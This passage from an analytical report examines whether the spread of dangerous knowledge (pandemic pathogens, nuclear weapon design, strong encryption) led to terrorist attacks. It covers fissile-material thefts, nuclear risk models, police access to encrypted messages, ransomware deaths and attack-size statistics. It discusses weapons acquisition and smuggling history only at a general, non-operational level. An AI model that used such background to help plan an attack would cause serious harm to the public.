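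If each infected person infects two others (an R of 2), starting with 100 infections instead of one puts an outbreak less than seven rounds of transmission ahead, since seven doublings multiply a number by 128. The final size barely changes. In the simplest epidemic model, with the same R and no immunity or countermeasures, about 80 percent of the population eventually catches the disease, whether the outbreak begins with ten people or a thousand. A very small outbreak may die out by chance, but once one takes hold, its spread no longer depends on how much of the pathogen the attacker made. COVID-19 began with a small number of infections and killed millions of people.

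Past attacks cannot put a useful upper limit on this danger. None of the 28 biological attacks in START's database killed thousands of people. Even if all 28 had been comparable tests of the same kind of weapon, that result would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with up to about a 10 percent chance of an attack killing that many. But many used toxins, and no known terrorist attack has used a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, so the record provides no direct evidence of how often such an attack would kill thousands.

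Other factors should also keep such attacks rare. Governments guard the most dangerous pathogens; only two laboratories, for example, officially hold smallpox. Vaccines, isolation and treatment can slow an outbreak or reduce its death toll. A contagious disease would also reach the attacker's own supporters, which makes it useless to a movement that wants to win territory or concessions. This would not necessarily deter a group like Aum, which wanted to hasten the end of the world and expected only its own members to be saved.

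## Why did nuclear design knowledge spread without nuclear terrorism?

Governments treated the design of nuclear weapons as one of their most important secrets, but by the end of the 1970s outsiders had worked out the main principles from public sources. No non-state group has exploded a nuclear weapon, and there is no public evidence that any has obtained enough material to build one. Knowledge spread without attacks, as it did in biology, but the main obstacle was obtaining a scarce material, whereas in biology it was a shortage of practical skill.

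### The Nth Country Experiment

In early 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons, and American officials worried about who would be next. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, decided to find out how hard it would be for another country, the "Nth", to design a bomb without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that published newly declassified papers on the project, reports that the laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Both had just finished their physics PhDs and neither had worked on weapons. Robert Selden, another new PhD, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

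The physicists had to produce a credible design for a weapon with "militarily significant" explosive power. They could use the laboratory's computers, but could read only unclassified literature. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because a member's facial expression could have revealed that they were on the right track.

They finished in three years, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible, but the government has blacked out most of their conclusions. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, told the team the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and too big for a missile but small enough for a truck. The team could have finished much sooner with a simpler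 type of weapon, but chose a harder one partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

Frank did not think just any three physicists could have produced the Livermore design. The laboratory was selective, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also doubted that anyone could pass on the ability to make a bomb "on a few pieces of paper". Nobody built the design, so the experiment did not test the tacit knowledge needed to machine and assemble a weapon.

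It also left out plutonium production, which an appendix to the report identifies as the major expense. The physicists were allowed to assume that their imaginary country had plutonium, explosives plants and workshops. The plutonium plants would have cost about $60 million, or roughly $600 million in today's money, and employed several hundred people.

### A student's paper and a magazine article

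Ted Taylor, a former American weapons designer, argued in the 1970s that getting fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium a nuclear weapon needs) was the only real barrier to building a crude bomb. He wanted governments to guard the material better. John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, set out to prove Taylor right by designing a bomb from public information.

Phillips handed in his paper in 1976. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave it an A and took it out of circulation. The press called Phillips the "A-Bomb Kid", and some stories implied that he had built a weapon. Dyson thought the sketch was too rough for anyone to say whether the bomb would explode, so the paper is much weaker evidence than the Livermore design. Dyson was frightened by how quickly a twenty-year-old had collected the information. In 1977 someone from the Pakistani embassy tried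 to buy the design, and Phillips went to the FBI.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the explanation together from public documents and interviews. The government sued, arguing that the law made such information secret even if a private citizen had worked it out independently. A federal judge blocked publication in March, but the government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The magazine published the article that autumn.

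The article did not enable terrorists to build a hydrogen bomb, since such a bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. But the case shows how hard it is to keep a scientific idea secret once outsiders can rediscover it. American officials still protect the engineering details, and the National Security Archive, which usually campaigns for disclosure, finds it hard to fault them.

### Why fissile material was the bottleneck

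Less than one percent of natural uranium is the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent this isotope, and enriching uranium that far takes a large industrial plant. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so countries make it in reactors and then separate it from the intensely radioactive fuel in a specialised plant. Both routes take years, need unusual equipment and leave traces that inspectors and intelligence agencies know how to look for.

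A non-state group would almost certainly have to steal fissile material, buy it or persuade a government to hand it over. Bomb-makers can find fertiliser in any farming district, but fissile material exists at a limited number of sites, nearly all under government control. Governments can therefore guard it or get rid of it.

Governments have reduced the number of places where terrorists could get material for a nuclear bomb. According to the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2018), 52 countries had weapons-usable material in 1991 and 24 did by 2016. More than fifty civilian research reactors closed or switched to fuel unsuitable for weapons. Ukraine, which had kept some of its material in Sevastopol, in Crimea, gave up the last of it in 2012. Two years later, Russia seized Crimea and armed groups took over government buildings in eastern Ukraine.

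The collapse of the Soviet Union was the hardest test of nuclear security. About 22,000 smaller, tactical nuclear weapons were scattered across 14 of the new countries. Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, said in December 1991 that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their arsenal, as many as 250 weapons could go missing. The United States paid for much of the work to secure and dismantle the arsenal. Allison reports that, twenty-five years later, no loose weapons had been found.

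Raw fissile material was less secure than finished weapons. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) reports that, as late as the mid-2000s, some research reactors using weapons-usable uranium were protected by little more than a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Terrorists had already shown they could overcome much stronger defences. But Matthew Bunn, a former White House adviser on nuclear security, found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a site with the clear aim of stealing nuclear material, which he called "something of a puzzle".

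### Thefts and smuggling

Workers stole fissile material after the Soviet collapse. In 1992 an employee of a research plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, took 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months. Police arrested him by chance at a railway station while he was on his way to look for a buyer. He had hoped to get about $500 to buy a new stove and a refrigerator, according to Zaitseva and Steinhausler.

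Other thieves took more. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Fissile Material Trafficking in the Newly Independent States (NIS) 1991-2001* lists about three kilograms of highly enriched uranium seized in St Petersburg in 1994, and 2.7 kilograms that police found in a parked car in Prague that December after an anonymous tip. In Munich the same year, officers posing as buyers seized a smaller amount of plutonium.

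The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material. It lists 4,626 from 1993 to 2025, 359 of them probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 14 percent of all the incidents involved nuclear material, and much of that would be useless for a weapon. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material were of a few grams, and the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994, according to the IAEA.

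The database also records 730 thefts and attempted thefts. More than half took place during transport (Nuclear News, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). Most of the stolen or lost items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Thieves may have taken them for their resale or scrap value. An IAEA fact sheet (2019) reports that of 285 incidents linked to trafficking or malicious use up to 2018, 12 involved highly enriched uranium and two involved plutonium, the most dangerous materials.

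These figures are only partly reassuring. Governments report voluntarily, and a theft that nobody notices cannot appear in the database. The IAEA does not know how many sales succeeded. In some cases there were signs that the seized material was a sample from a larger stock.

But the known cases suggest that thieves had trouble finding buyers. Bunn found no confirmed theft that terrorists had instigated. Most traffickers stole first and looked for a buyer afterwards, and an eager buyer might be an undercover policeman. A terrorist group looking for a seller faced the same risk, and could also be defrauded. A former al-Qaeda member testified that the group tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s, and the sellers may well have been swindlers.

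### What the Khan network sold

The most damaging leak of nuclear technology came from a government scientist, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. He worked in the Dutch enrichment industry in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs home, where he led Pakistan's enrichment programme. He later ran an international network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Workshops in Malaysia made some of the parts. Libya also received a design for a nuclear weapon.

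The Khan network's known customers were all governments. It mostly sold the means to make fissile material, and a buyer still needed a country's resources to use them. Even with oil money, centrifuge parts and a weapon design, Libya had enriched no significant amount of uranium when it abandoned its weapons programme in 2003. This is better evidence than the Livermore experiment that a design is not enough, because Libya was trying to build a real bomb.

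Terrorists could also find experts willing to talk. In August 2001, two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists who were not part of Khan's network met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan and discussed nuclear weapons. American forces invaded a few months later, searched al-Qaeda's camps and houses, and found documents showing an interest in nuclear weapons but no fissile material.

Very few groups have seriously tried to get a nuclear bomb. *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism*, a 2011 study that Bunn helped to write, names al-Qaeda, Aum Shinrikyo and groups from the North Caucasus. According to the study, a technically sophisticated group could plausibly make and deliver a crude bomb if it got enough fissile material. Selden, who had helped design the Livermore bomb, also thought a terrorist group could do it if it had a lot of technical skill and resources.

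### Forecasts and outcomes

President John F. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that the world could have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and at one point said 25. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few weapons and then dismantled them. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to limit nuclear testing, so he was describing what could happen if governments did nothing. Governments signed such a treaty a few months later, and in 1968 they agreed to a broader one against the spread of nuclear weapons.

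Forecasts of nuclear terrorism have also not come true so far. In a 2004 book, Allison wrote that, without further action, terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb somewhere within ten years. He bet colleagues $51 to their $49 that it would happen by the end of 2014, and lost. In 2018 he put the chance of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51 percent or more.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
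|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1963 | 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s | Nine today |
| Allison, 2004 | Better-than-even chance of nuclear terrorism by the end of 2014 | None |
| Security experts polled by Senator Richard Lugar, 2005 | 29% chance of a nuclear attack in ten years, on average | None |
| Bunn, 2006 (a worked example) | 29% chance of nuclear terrorism in ten years | None |
| Allison, 2018 | At least a 51% chance of nuclear terrorism by the end of 2024 | None |

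The absence of attacks doesn't settle who was right, because even if Allison's odds were correct, there was about a one-in-four chance that both of his forecasts would miss. But the misses should make us somewhat less confident in his estimates. His main defence is that governments lowered the odds by taking measures to prevent an attack. That could explain the first miss, since he had assumed they would not do much more. It explains the second less well, because by 2018 he had already taken most of those measures into account.

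Bunn's estimate is easier to examine because he shows his calculation. He assumes that two groups are capable enough to have some chance of success, and that each has a 30 percent chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a bomb or fissile material, which gives 0.6 attempts a year. An attempt can rely on outside thieves, insiders, the black market or a friendly government, and he puts the average chance of success across these routes at 20 percent. A group that gets a bomb or material then has a 40 percent chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70 percent chance of delivering that bomb. Multiplying these last three probabilities gives a 5.6 percent chance of a nuclear attack per attempt, or about 3.4 percent per year and 29 percent per decade.

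Bunn calls this one plausible set of numbers, and small changes to them make a large difference to the risk. If the chances of acquiring the material and of building the bomb were both half as high, the risk per decade would fall to 8 percent. His estimate of the number of attempts may also be too high. Bunn counts three to six known attempts in the previous fifteen years, which implies 0.2 to 0.4 a year. With his other numbers unchanged, that rate would make the risk 11 to 21 percent per decade.

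The model also implies that better knowledge of how to build a bomb adds less risk when the material is harder to get. Suppose that perfect instructions and expert help made building the bomb certain, instead of 40 percent likely. The risk per decade would double to about 60 percent. But if better security had already cut the chance of getting the material from 20 percent to 2 percent, the same improvement in knowledge would raise the risk only from about 3 percent to 8 percent.

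Published estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism have ranged from more than one in two per year to one in three billion. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a specialist blog, discussed a claim that the risk was 20 percent a year, which would make an attack almost 90 percent likely within a decade. The blog put the figure about ten times lower because fissile material is so hard to get.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

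In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), the political scientist John Mueller argues that the fear of nuclear weapons has done more harm than their spread. He says that few countries have or want them, and that they seem to be out of terrorists' reach. In his view, a major reason they spread more slowly than people predicted is that most governments came to see them as a waste of money and scientific talent. He notes that when China got the bomb in 1964, the head of the CIA called nuclear war "almost inevitable".

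Mueller argues that nuclear terrorism is unlikely because a group would have to overcome about twenty obstacles, from finding a corrupt insider to smuggling the finished bomb to its target without anyone giving the plot away. With a one-in-three chance of overcoming each obstacle, the group would succeed about once in 3.5 billion attempts, and with even odds at each, about once in a million.

The list usefully shows how much could go wrong, but the calculation is not a reliable estimate. Like the simple models of multi-step attacks, it treats the obstacles as independent, which they probably are not. The result also depends on how finely the plot is divided. If each obstacle is given even odds, splitting one into two halves the estimated chance of success without making the plot any harder. Bunn's model divides the plot too little, combining months of secret work into a single 40 percent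 chance that is largely a guess.

The early 1990s probably provide the best evidence on whether controls prevented an attack. Security at many Russian sites was poor, workers were stealing weapons-usable uranium, and Aum Shinrikyo had money, thousands of Russian followers and an interest in buying a warhead. No sale is known. Because controls were at their weakest, this supports Mueller's view that the practical difficulties are greater than they look. But the period was short, very few groups were interested, and a single well-connected middleman could have changed the outcome. Luck may therefore be part of the explanation, particularly as police found some of the stolen material through chance and anonymous tips.

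Controls are more likely to have helped prevent nuclear terrorism in the years since. Many of the easiest places to steal from no longer hold any weapons-usable material, and the American campaign against al-Qaeda after 2001 killed or captured most of the people who might have organised a nuclear plot. Mueller's low estimate partly depends on such measures, because guards and police are among the obstacles that make a plot unlikely to succeed.

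The two sides disagree less about securing fissile material than about what else the threat justifies. Bunn assumes that an attack would cost $4 trillion, so even a 1 percent chance per decade would mean an expected loss of $40 billion, enough to justify a lot of spending on security at reactors. The Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank where Mueller is a senior fellow, calls the chance of terrorists acquiring a nuclear weapon "vanishingly low" and warns mainly against wars and sanctions meant to stop countries getting the bomb. According to the introduction to *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder 2016), Cheney, by then vice president, argued that the government should treat a 1 percent chance of terrorists developing a nuclear weapon as a certainty. Bunn's reasoning does not justify going that far, because it would mean acting as if the expected loss were $4 trillion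 rather than $40 billion.

Publishing the principles of bomb design did little to help terrorists while governments could control the fissile material. That control depended as much on the physical difficulty of making the material as on policy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined "easy nukes" that anyone could make from common materials. If such weapons were possible, the information in Phillips's paper could have been catastrophic.

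Nobody has set off a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, and scarcity can't explain why. Hospitals and factories around the world have suitable sources, and thieves regularly steal them. Allison considered a dirty bomb "simply a matter of when, not if". In 1995 Chechen separatists left a container of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park and told journalists where to find it, but did not blow it up. After a woman in Maine shot her neo-Nazi husband in 2008, investigators found radioactive material and dirty-bomb instructions in his house, though officials said the material posed no threat.

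The most likely reason attackers have shown little interest in dirty bombs is that one would cause panic and an expensive clean-up but would probably kill few people beyond those hit by the blast. Attackers who want to kill can do more with the explosives alone, or with a rifle. Their lack of interest is therefore weak evidence about what they would do with a real nuclear weapon, which could kill tens of thousands of people at once.

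## Did strong encryption lead to more or worse attacks?

Governments could keep nuclear weapons from terrorists because they controlled the fissile material, but encryption requires no scarce material. It is mathematics that runs on any computer, so governments could do little to restrict it once people outside government had worked it out. Encryption kills nobody by itself, but people feared it would hide plots from the police and so make attacks of every kind more likely to succeed.

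### How encryption left government hands

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is "strong" if nobody can find the key by trying every possibility. A 128-bit key, a common length, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine testing a trillion keys a second would need roughly ten billion billion years to try them all.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages had to agree on a secret key in advance, which was practical for embassies but difficult for strangers. In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution called public-key cryptography. In its best-known form, each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps private a related key that decrypts those messages. Mathematicians at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, had found the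 same idea a few years earlier, but the agency kept it secret until 1997, two decades after Diffie and Hellman's paper.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, free software that gave anyone with a personal computer encryption that intelligence agencies could not break. It soon spread abroad, and because American law treated strong encryption as a munition, the government investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while the government held copies of the keys. Companies and civil liberties groups objected, a researcher found a serious flaw, and hardly anyone bought it. In January 2000 the government lifted most of its export restrictions on commercial encryption.

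PGP was awkward, and few people used it. Encryption became widely used when phone apps began encrypting messages automatically. WhatsApp has offered end-to-end encryption, which stops even the company from reading messages, to over a billion users since April 2016 (Hartel and van Wegberg, *Going dark?*, 2021). The French parliament's intelligence committee cites an estimate that 97 percent of messages from mobile phones now go through messaging apps, and that 60 to 80 percent of those are end-to-end encrypted (Délégation parlementaire au renseignement, 2026).

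### The prediction

In July 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, warned the Senate that widespread use of encryption that left the police without a spare key "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism" (Freeh, 1997, *Statement of Louis J. Freeh*). He wanted users to deposit a spare key with a trusted third party, which would give it to the police if they had legal authority. Congress never required this, and the kind of encryption he feared is now widespread, so we can test his prediction.

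Freeh had little evidence of harm at the time. Encryption had frustrated five of the FBI's court-approved intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996. One of his examples was a plot to blow up 11 American airliners, in which one plotter kept encrypted files on his laptop. But police in Manila uncovered the plot after a chemical fire in the plotters' flat, so it failed despite the encryption. Denning and Baugh (1997) heard of only a few investigations that had failed because of encryption, including two of intellectual property theft and one of counterfeiting, though they thought encryption could become a serious threat.

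### Wiretaps and locked phones

American courts publish a yearly count of wiretaps that encountered encryption. In the table below, the number that encountered encryption in 2015 comes from The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016). The other counts come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* and its report for the year before.

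| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Wiretaps that met encryption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 26% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30% |

The Intercept's sceptical headline was fair in 2016, but the figures now support the FBI's position much more than they did then. In 2025, officials could not read the messages in 486 of the 525 encrypted cases. Prosecutors filed no report on 329 of that year's wiretaps, and 37 percent of those with a report involved encryption.

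Even this may understate the change, because investigators have little reason to request a wiretap on someone who uses only encrypted apps. This may partly explain why the number of wiretaps fell by 58 percent in ten years, though the total also changes for administrative reasons. For example, the Drug Enforcement Administration went from 1,157 wiretaps in 2024 to 416 in 2025 after clearing a backlog.

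These figures show that the police have lost access to many conversations, but we can learn very little from them about attacks. About 83 percent of the 2025 applications involved drugs, and the count leaves out wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the FBI uses in many terrorism investigations.

The FBI greatly overstated the number of locked phones it could not open. Its director, Christopher Wray, said in January 2018 that the bureau had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the previous fiscal year, each tied to "a specific threat", as the ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones* reports. That May the FBI admitted that programming errors had inflated the number. The real figure was between 1,000 and 2,000, according to Fortune (2018). Pfefferkorn (2018), in *Why Jimmy Can't Count*, notes that officials had used the inflated figures in speeches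 and testimony since at least June 2017. Even a thousand locked phones is a real problem for investigators, but nobody has published how many of them belonged to people planning an attack. An FBI official conceded in 2015 that the bureau had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015).

### Paris and Brussels

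The attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015, which killed 130 people, became the main example in the debate about "going dark", the FBI's name for its loss of access to communications. The evidence on how the attackers communicated is mixed. According to the Washington Examiner, a French police report describes three disciplined teams who used new phones and then threw them away, or took phones from their victims.

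Investigators found a phone in a bin near the Bataclan concert hall, according to trial notes by AfVT (2021), a French association for victims of terrorism. Seven hours before the attacks, someone had downloaded Telegram, a messaging app that offers encryption, onto a phone found outside the hall. *How Terrorists Use Encryption* (Graham, 2016) reports that police documents mention no messages recovered from the app. Officials later said the attackers had used WhatsApp and Telegram for some time beforehand, but that the content of their messages might never be known (The Washington Times, 2015).

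The attackers probably used encryption, but it's doubtful that they depended on it. Three of the plot's coordinators had travelled from Syria to Europe and could talk to the others in person. *The Islamic State's External Operations and the French-Belgian Nexus* (Brisard and Jackson, 2016) reports that nearly all the attackers returned on forged Syrian passports among the refugees arriving that year, even though some of them were on European watchlists. Better border checks might have stopped several of them without access to their messages.

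The Brussels bombings of March 2016, by the same network, are better evidence for Freeh's view. The bomb-maker, Najim Laachraoui, spent four months in hiding while American and European agencies searched the internet for him. He discussed targets, explosives and safe houses with a commander in Syria, mainly over Telegram, and the agencies intercepted none of it, according to ProPublica's *ISIS via WhatsApp*. They learned what he had written from a laptop that police found after the bombings. Belgian police were monitoring at least 89 phones, and in November 2015 they overheard a fugitive say that the group was going into action, but not where or when. They could have learned much more from the Telegram messages.

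Other plotters were careless. Tyler Vilus, whom the Islamic State had sent to attack France, texted his commander without encryption from a Turkish detention centre, and French prosecutors used the message against him. A recruit named Reda Hame learned an elaborate method for sending secret messages and then forgot the passwords. In Italy, a suspect played an encrypted voice message aloud in his car, where the police had hidden a microphone.

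### Would the police have stopped more attacks?

Intercepted messages have helped stop large plots. Graham credits American intelligence with helping to foil a 2006 plan to destroy airliners over the Atlantic and a 2009 plan to bomb New York. Even a small loss of the ability to intercept messages could matter. In Benda and Doctor's collection of American bomb plots, the authorities foiled 80 percent before the attack began. If encryption cut that to 70 percent (an invented figure), the number of plots that went ahead would rise by half, from 20 to 30 in every hundred.

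Nobody can measure how much encryption has hurt police efforts to prevent attacks, because police rarely know what an unread message contained or whether they would have understood it in time. On the morning of the May 2015 attack in Garland, Texas, one of the two gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages with an Islamic State operative, which the FBI could not read. The messages may have contained the plan or only encouragement, and agents would have had a few hours at most to act on them.

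Without encryption, some of the plotters would have met in person or used couriers, code words and disposable phones, as the Paris attackers partly did. These methods are slower and riskier, particularly for a commander in Syria directing someone in Brussels. The known cases are also a biased sample, because careless plotters are more likely to get caught and an undetected plot leaves no record unless it goes ahead.

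Deaths from jihadist attacks in the European Union fell between 2015 and 2018, while encrypted messaging was spreading quickly. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 150 deaths in 2015, 135 in 2016, 62 in 2017 and 13 in 2018. Over the same period, the Islamic State was losing its territory, and with it the ability to train people and send them back to Europe. This timing suggests that if encryption made plots harder to stop, the effect was much smaller than that of the group's rise and fall.

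Freeh was right that police would lose much of their access to suspects' messages, but wrong that this would devastate their ability to prevent terrorism. We can't rule out that encryption allowed a few attacks that police would otherwise have stopped, possibly including the one in Brussels.

### How the police adapted

End-to-end encryption hides what people write, but usually not who contacted whom, when, and from where. Police use this metadata to map networks and locate suspects. They also rely on informants, undercover officers and hidden microphones, and with legal permission they can sometimes hack a suspect's phone to read the messages on it.

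Police had their largest successes against companies that sold special encrypted phones to criminals. French gendarmes kept finding phones from one of these companies, EncroChat, in drug cases. They discovered that its servers were in France and obtained users' unencrypted messages, according to Eurojust (2020). By 2023 Europol had counted more than 6,500 arrests from the operation. The FBI secretly ran its own phone company, ANOM, and received copies of its customers' messages. In June 2021 the police announced more than 800 arrests from that operation.

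Such operations work when most of a company's customers are suspects. They would be much harder to justify against WhatsApp, because nearly all of its users are innocent, yet terrorists can use it just as easily.

Encryption made no clear difference to verdicts in Dutch courts. Hartel and van Wegberg examined a sample of 1,345 published judgments from 2015 to 2020. Courts convicted 93 percent of defendants who had used PGP phones, 95 percent of those who had used WhatsApp and 92 percent of a comparison group that had used neither. These results show that the police can build strong cases against people who use encryption. But prosecutors normally don't bring a case without enough evidence, so the study doesn't show how many investigations the police had to abandon because of encryption.

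The alternatives also take more work. French intelligence requests to collect data directly from devices rose from 2,418 in 2020 to 5,715 in 2024, judging by the opinions the oversight body issued. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement considers this method too complex and expensive to replace phone taps on the scale needed. It also reports that metadata is often not enough to prove the role of distant accomplices or the person who ordered a crime.

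### Ransomware

The worst harm from the spread of encryption has come from ransomware, which Freeh did not mention. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. In earlier extortion programs, an expert could recover the key from the program itself. In 1996, the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung showed that attackers could prevent this with public-key cryptography, because the program needs only the public key and the attacker keeps the private one.

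It took another 17 years for this to become a big business, because extortionists had no safe way to collect the money. Banks can trace payments and often reverse them. Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, gave extortionists a safer way, and in 2013 they used it to extort millions of dollars with a program called CryptoLocker. Dynamite had a similar lag, but politics seems to explain most of it.

Ransomware developers now rent their software to other criminals for a share of the ransom, so an attacker needs less skill than before. Someone still has to break into the victim's network, but AI systems that find and exploit software flaws could make that easier. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted a record $1.25 billion in ransom payments in 2023 and more than $800 million in each of the next two years. The disruption often costs far more than the ransom. Change Healthcare,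 which processes American medical claims, paid a $22 million ransom in 2024, but the attack cost its parent company about $3 billion that year.

Attacks on hospitals can also kill. When ransomware hit a hospital in Düsseldorf in 2020, an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, and she died. German prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway. The link is stronger in a 2024 London case, where an attack on a company that ran blood tests for several hospitals delayed a patient's results. The hospital trust found that the delay contributed to the patient's death.

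Hospitals can rarely tell which patients would have survived with working computers, so most of the effect does not show up in individual cases. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay instead compared death rates among patients covered by Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Normally, about three in 100 of those admitted die in hospital, but among those already there when an attack began, about four in 100 died. The economists estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on a small difference in death rates. It also leaves out younger patients, so the full toll may be higher.

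That is roughly as many people as the Las Vegas gunman killed in one night, but these deaths were spread over six years and many hospitals. Investigators have not tied as many as ten deaths to any single ransomware attack, so none counts as a mass-casualty attack in this report. Terrorism databases also leave out crimes committed only for money, so someone who studied encryption only through those databases would miss most of the harm.

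### Protection and the dispute over access

Encryption also prevents harm, and the harm it prevents is even harder to count. It protects bank payments, medical records and people whose governments want to arrest or kill them. Hartel and van Wegberg, citing letters from human rights groups, write that the encryption program PGP probably saved hundreds of lives in Kosovo.

In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the country's largest phone companies. The hackers reportedly reached systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. That December, officials from the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA advised Americans to use encrypted messaging. The FBI still wanted investigators to have access to encrypted messages, but the intrusion had shown that foreign spies can also use systems built for the police.

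Governments have kept asking for access to encrypted data. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to retain the ability to read data in iCloud, its online storage service. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest encryption option from British users. Court papers indicated that the order would have covered customers worldwide (Computer Weekly, *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*). The government refused to confirm that the order existed for almost two years, until a tribunal confirmed it on 19 November 2026 (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Apple has brought a second complaint, and the campaign group Liberty expects a final hearing of its own challenge in 2027 (Liberty, *Tell your MP*).

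In May 2026, France's Délégation parlementaire au renseignement called for access to selected encrypted messages, with the same safeguards as a phone tap. It opposed a proposed law that would have banned the government from requiring companies to weaken their encryption. It believes such access may be technically possible without making everyone less safe, and the European Commission has asked a group of experts to look for a way. Liberty's objection to such proposals is that criminals and hostile states would look for any way in that a company builds. Salt Typhoon makes that objection hard to dismiss, and nobody has yet demonstrated a system that avoids the problem at the scale of WhatsApp.

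Access to encrypted messages would probably help most against people who use whatever app their friends use, including many criminals and some terrorists. It would help less against an organised group, which could switch to another app or make its own. *Banning Encryption to Stop Terrorists* counts more than 180 messaging apps, 31 of them with code that anyone may copy and modify. In 2007 al-Qaeda released its own encryption program, which Graham describes as little more than PGP with a simpler interface.

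## What do the casualty figures show across weapons, and how far can they be trusted?

Attack databases make it possible to compare bombings, shootings and poisonings by the number of people killed. Statisticians have used them to estimate how often an attack as deadly as the one on 11 September 2001 should happen. The estimates vary widely because so few attacks have killed nearly that many people. The databases also cover only attacks that took place, with technologies that attackers could get, so a long quiet period is less reassuring than it looks.

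### Attack sizes since 1968

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed the RAND-MIPT database from 1968 to June 2006, which contained 9,101 fatal attacks. These attacks killed an average of 4.35 people, but the attack on New York on 11 September killed 2,749, about 7 percent of all the deaths in the data. If attack sizes followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, an attack that large would never happen.

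The death tolls of attacks that kill 12 or more people fit a power law, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. The frequency of attacks that kill x people is proportional to x^−α, where α is the exponent, and the share of attacks that reach at least a given size falls in proportion to size^−(α−1). Clauset and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 2.4, so attacks with at least 100 deaths are about 25 times rarer than attacks with at least ten (10^1.4), and attacks with at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer again. To show how strange such a distribution is, they note that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as their real heights, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

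They also fitted a separate curve for each type of weapon, this time counting the injured as well as the dead.

| Weapon | Attacks with casualties | Average casualties | Most casualties in one attack | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 254 | 2 | 107 | 2.6 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 4 | 1,058 | 2.4 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 19 | 5,213 | 2.5 |
| Fire | 133 | 17 | 1,200 | 1.9 |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 274 | 5,012 | 1.5 |
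| Other or unknown, including 11 September | 1,000 | 9 | 5,010 | 2.2 |

A lower exponent means that, among the largest attacks, frequency falls more slowly as casualties rise, but the weapon is not always deadlier. Explosives have a slightly higher exponent than firearms, but their power law applies only from 49 casualties upward, compared with five for firearms. The fitted curves imply that about 3 percent of bombings that hurt anyone would kill or injure at least 100 people, roughly ten times the share for shootings.

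The high casualty figures for chemical and biological attacks come almost entirely from the sarin attack in Tokyo. Its 5,012 casualties include many people who sought treatment but were not seriously injured. The other 18 attacks average about 11 casualties, fewer than a typical bombing.

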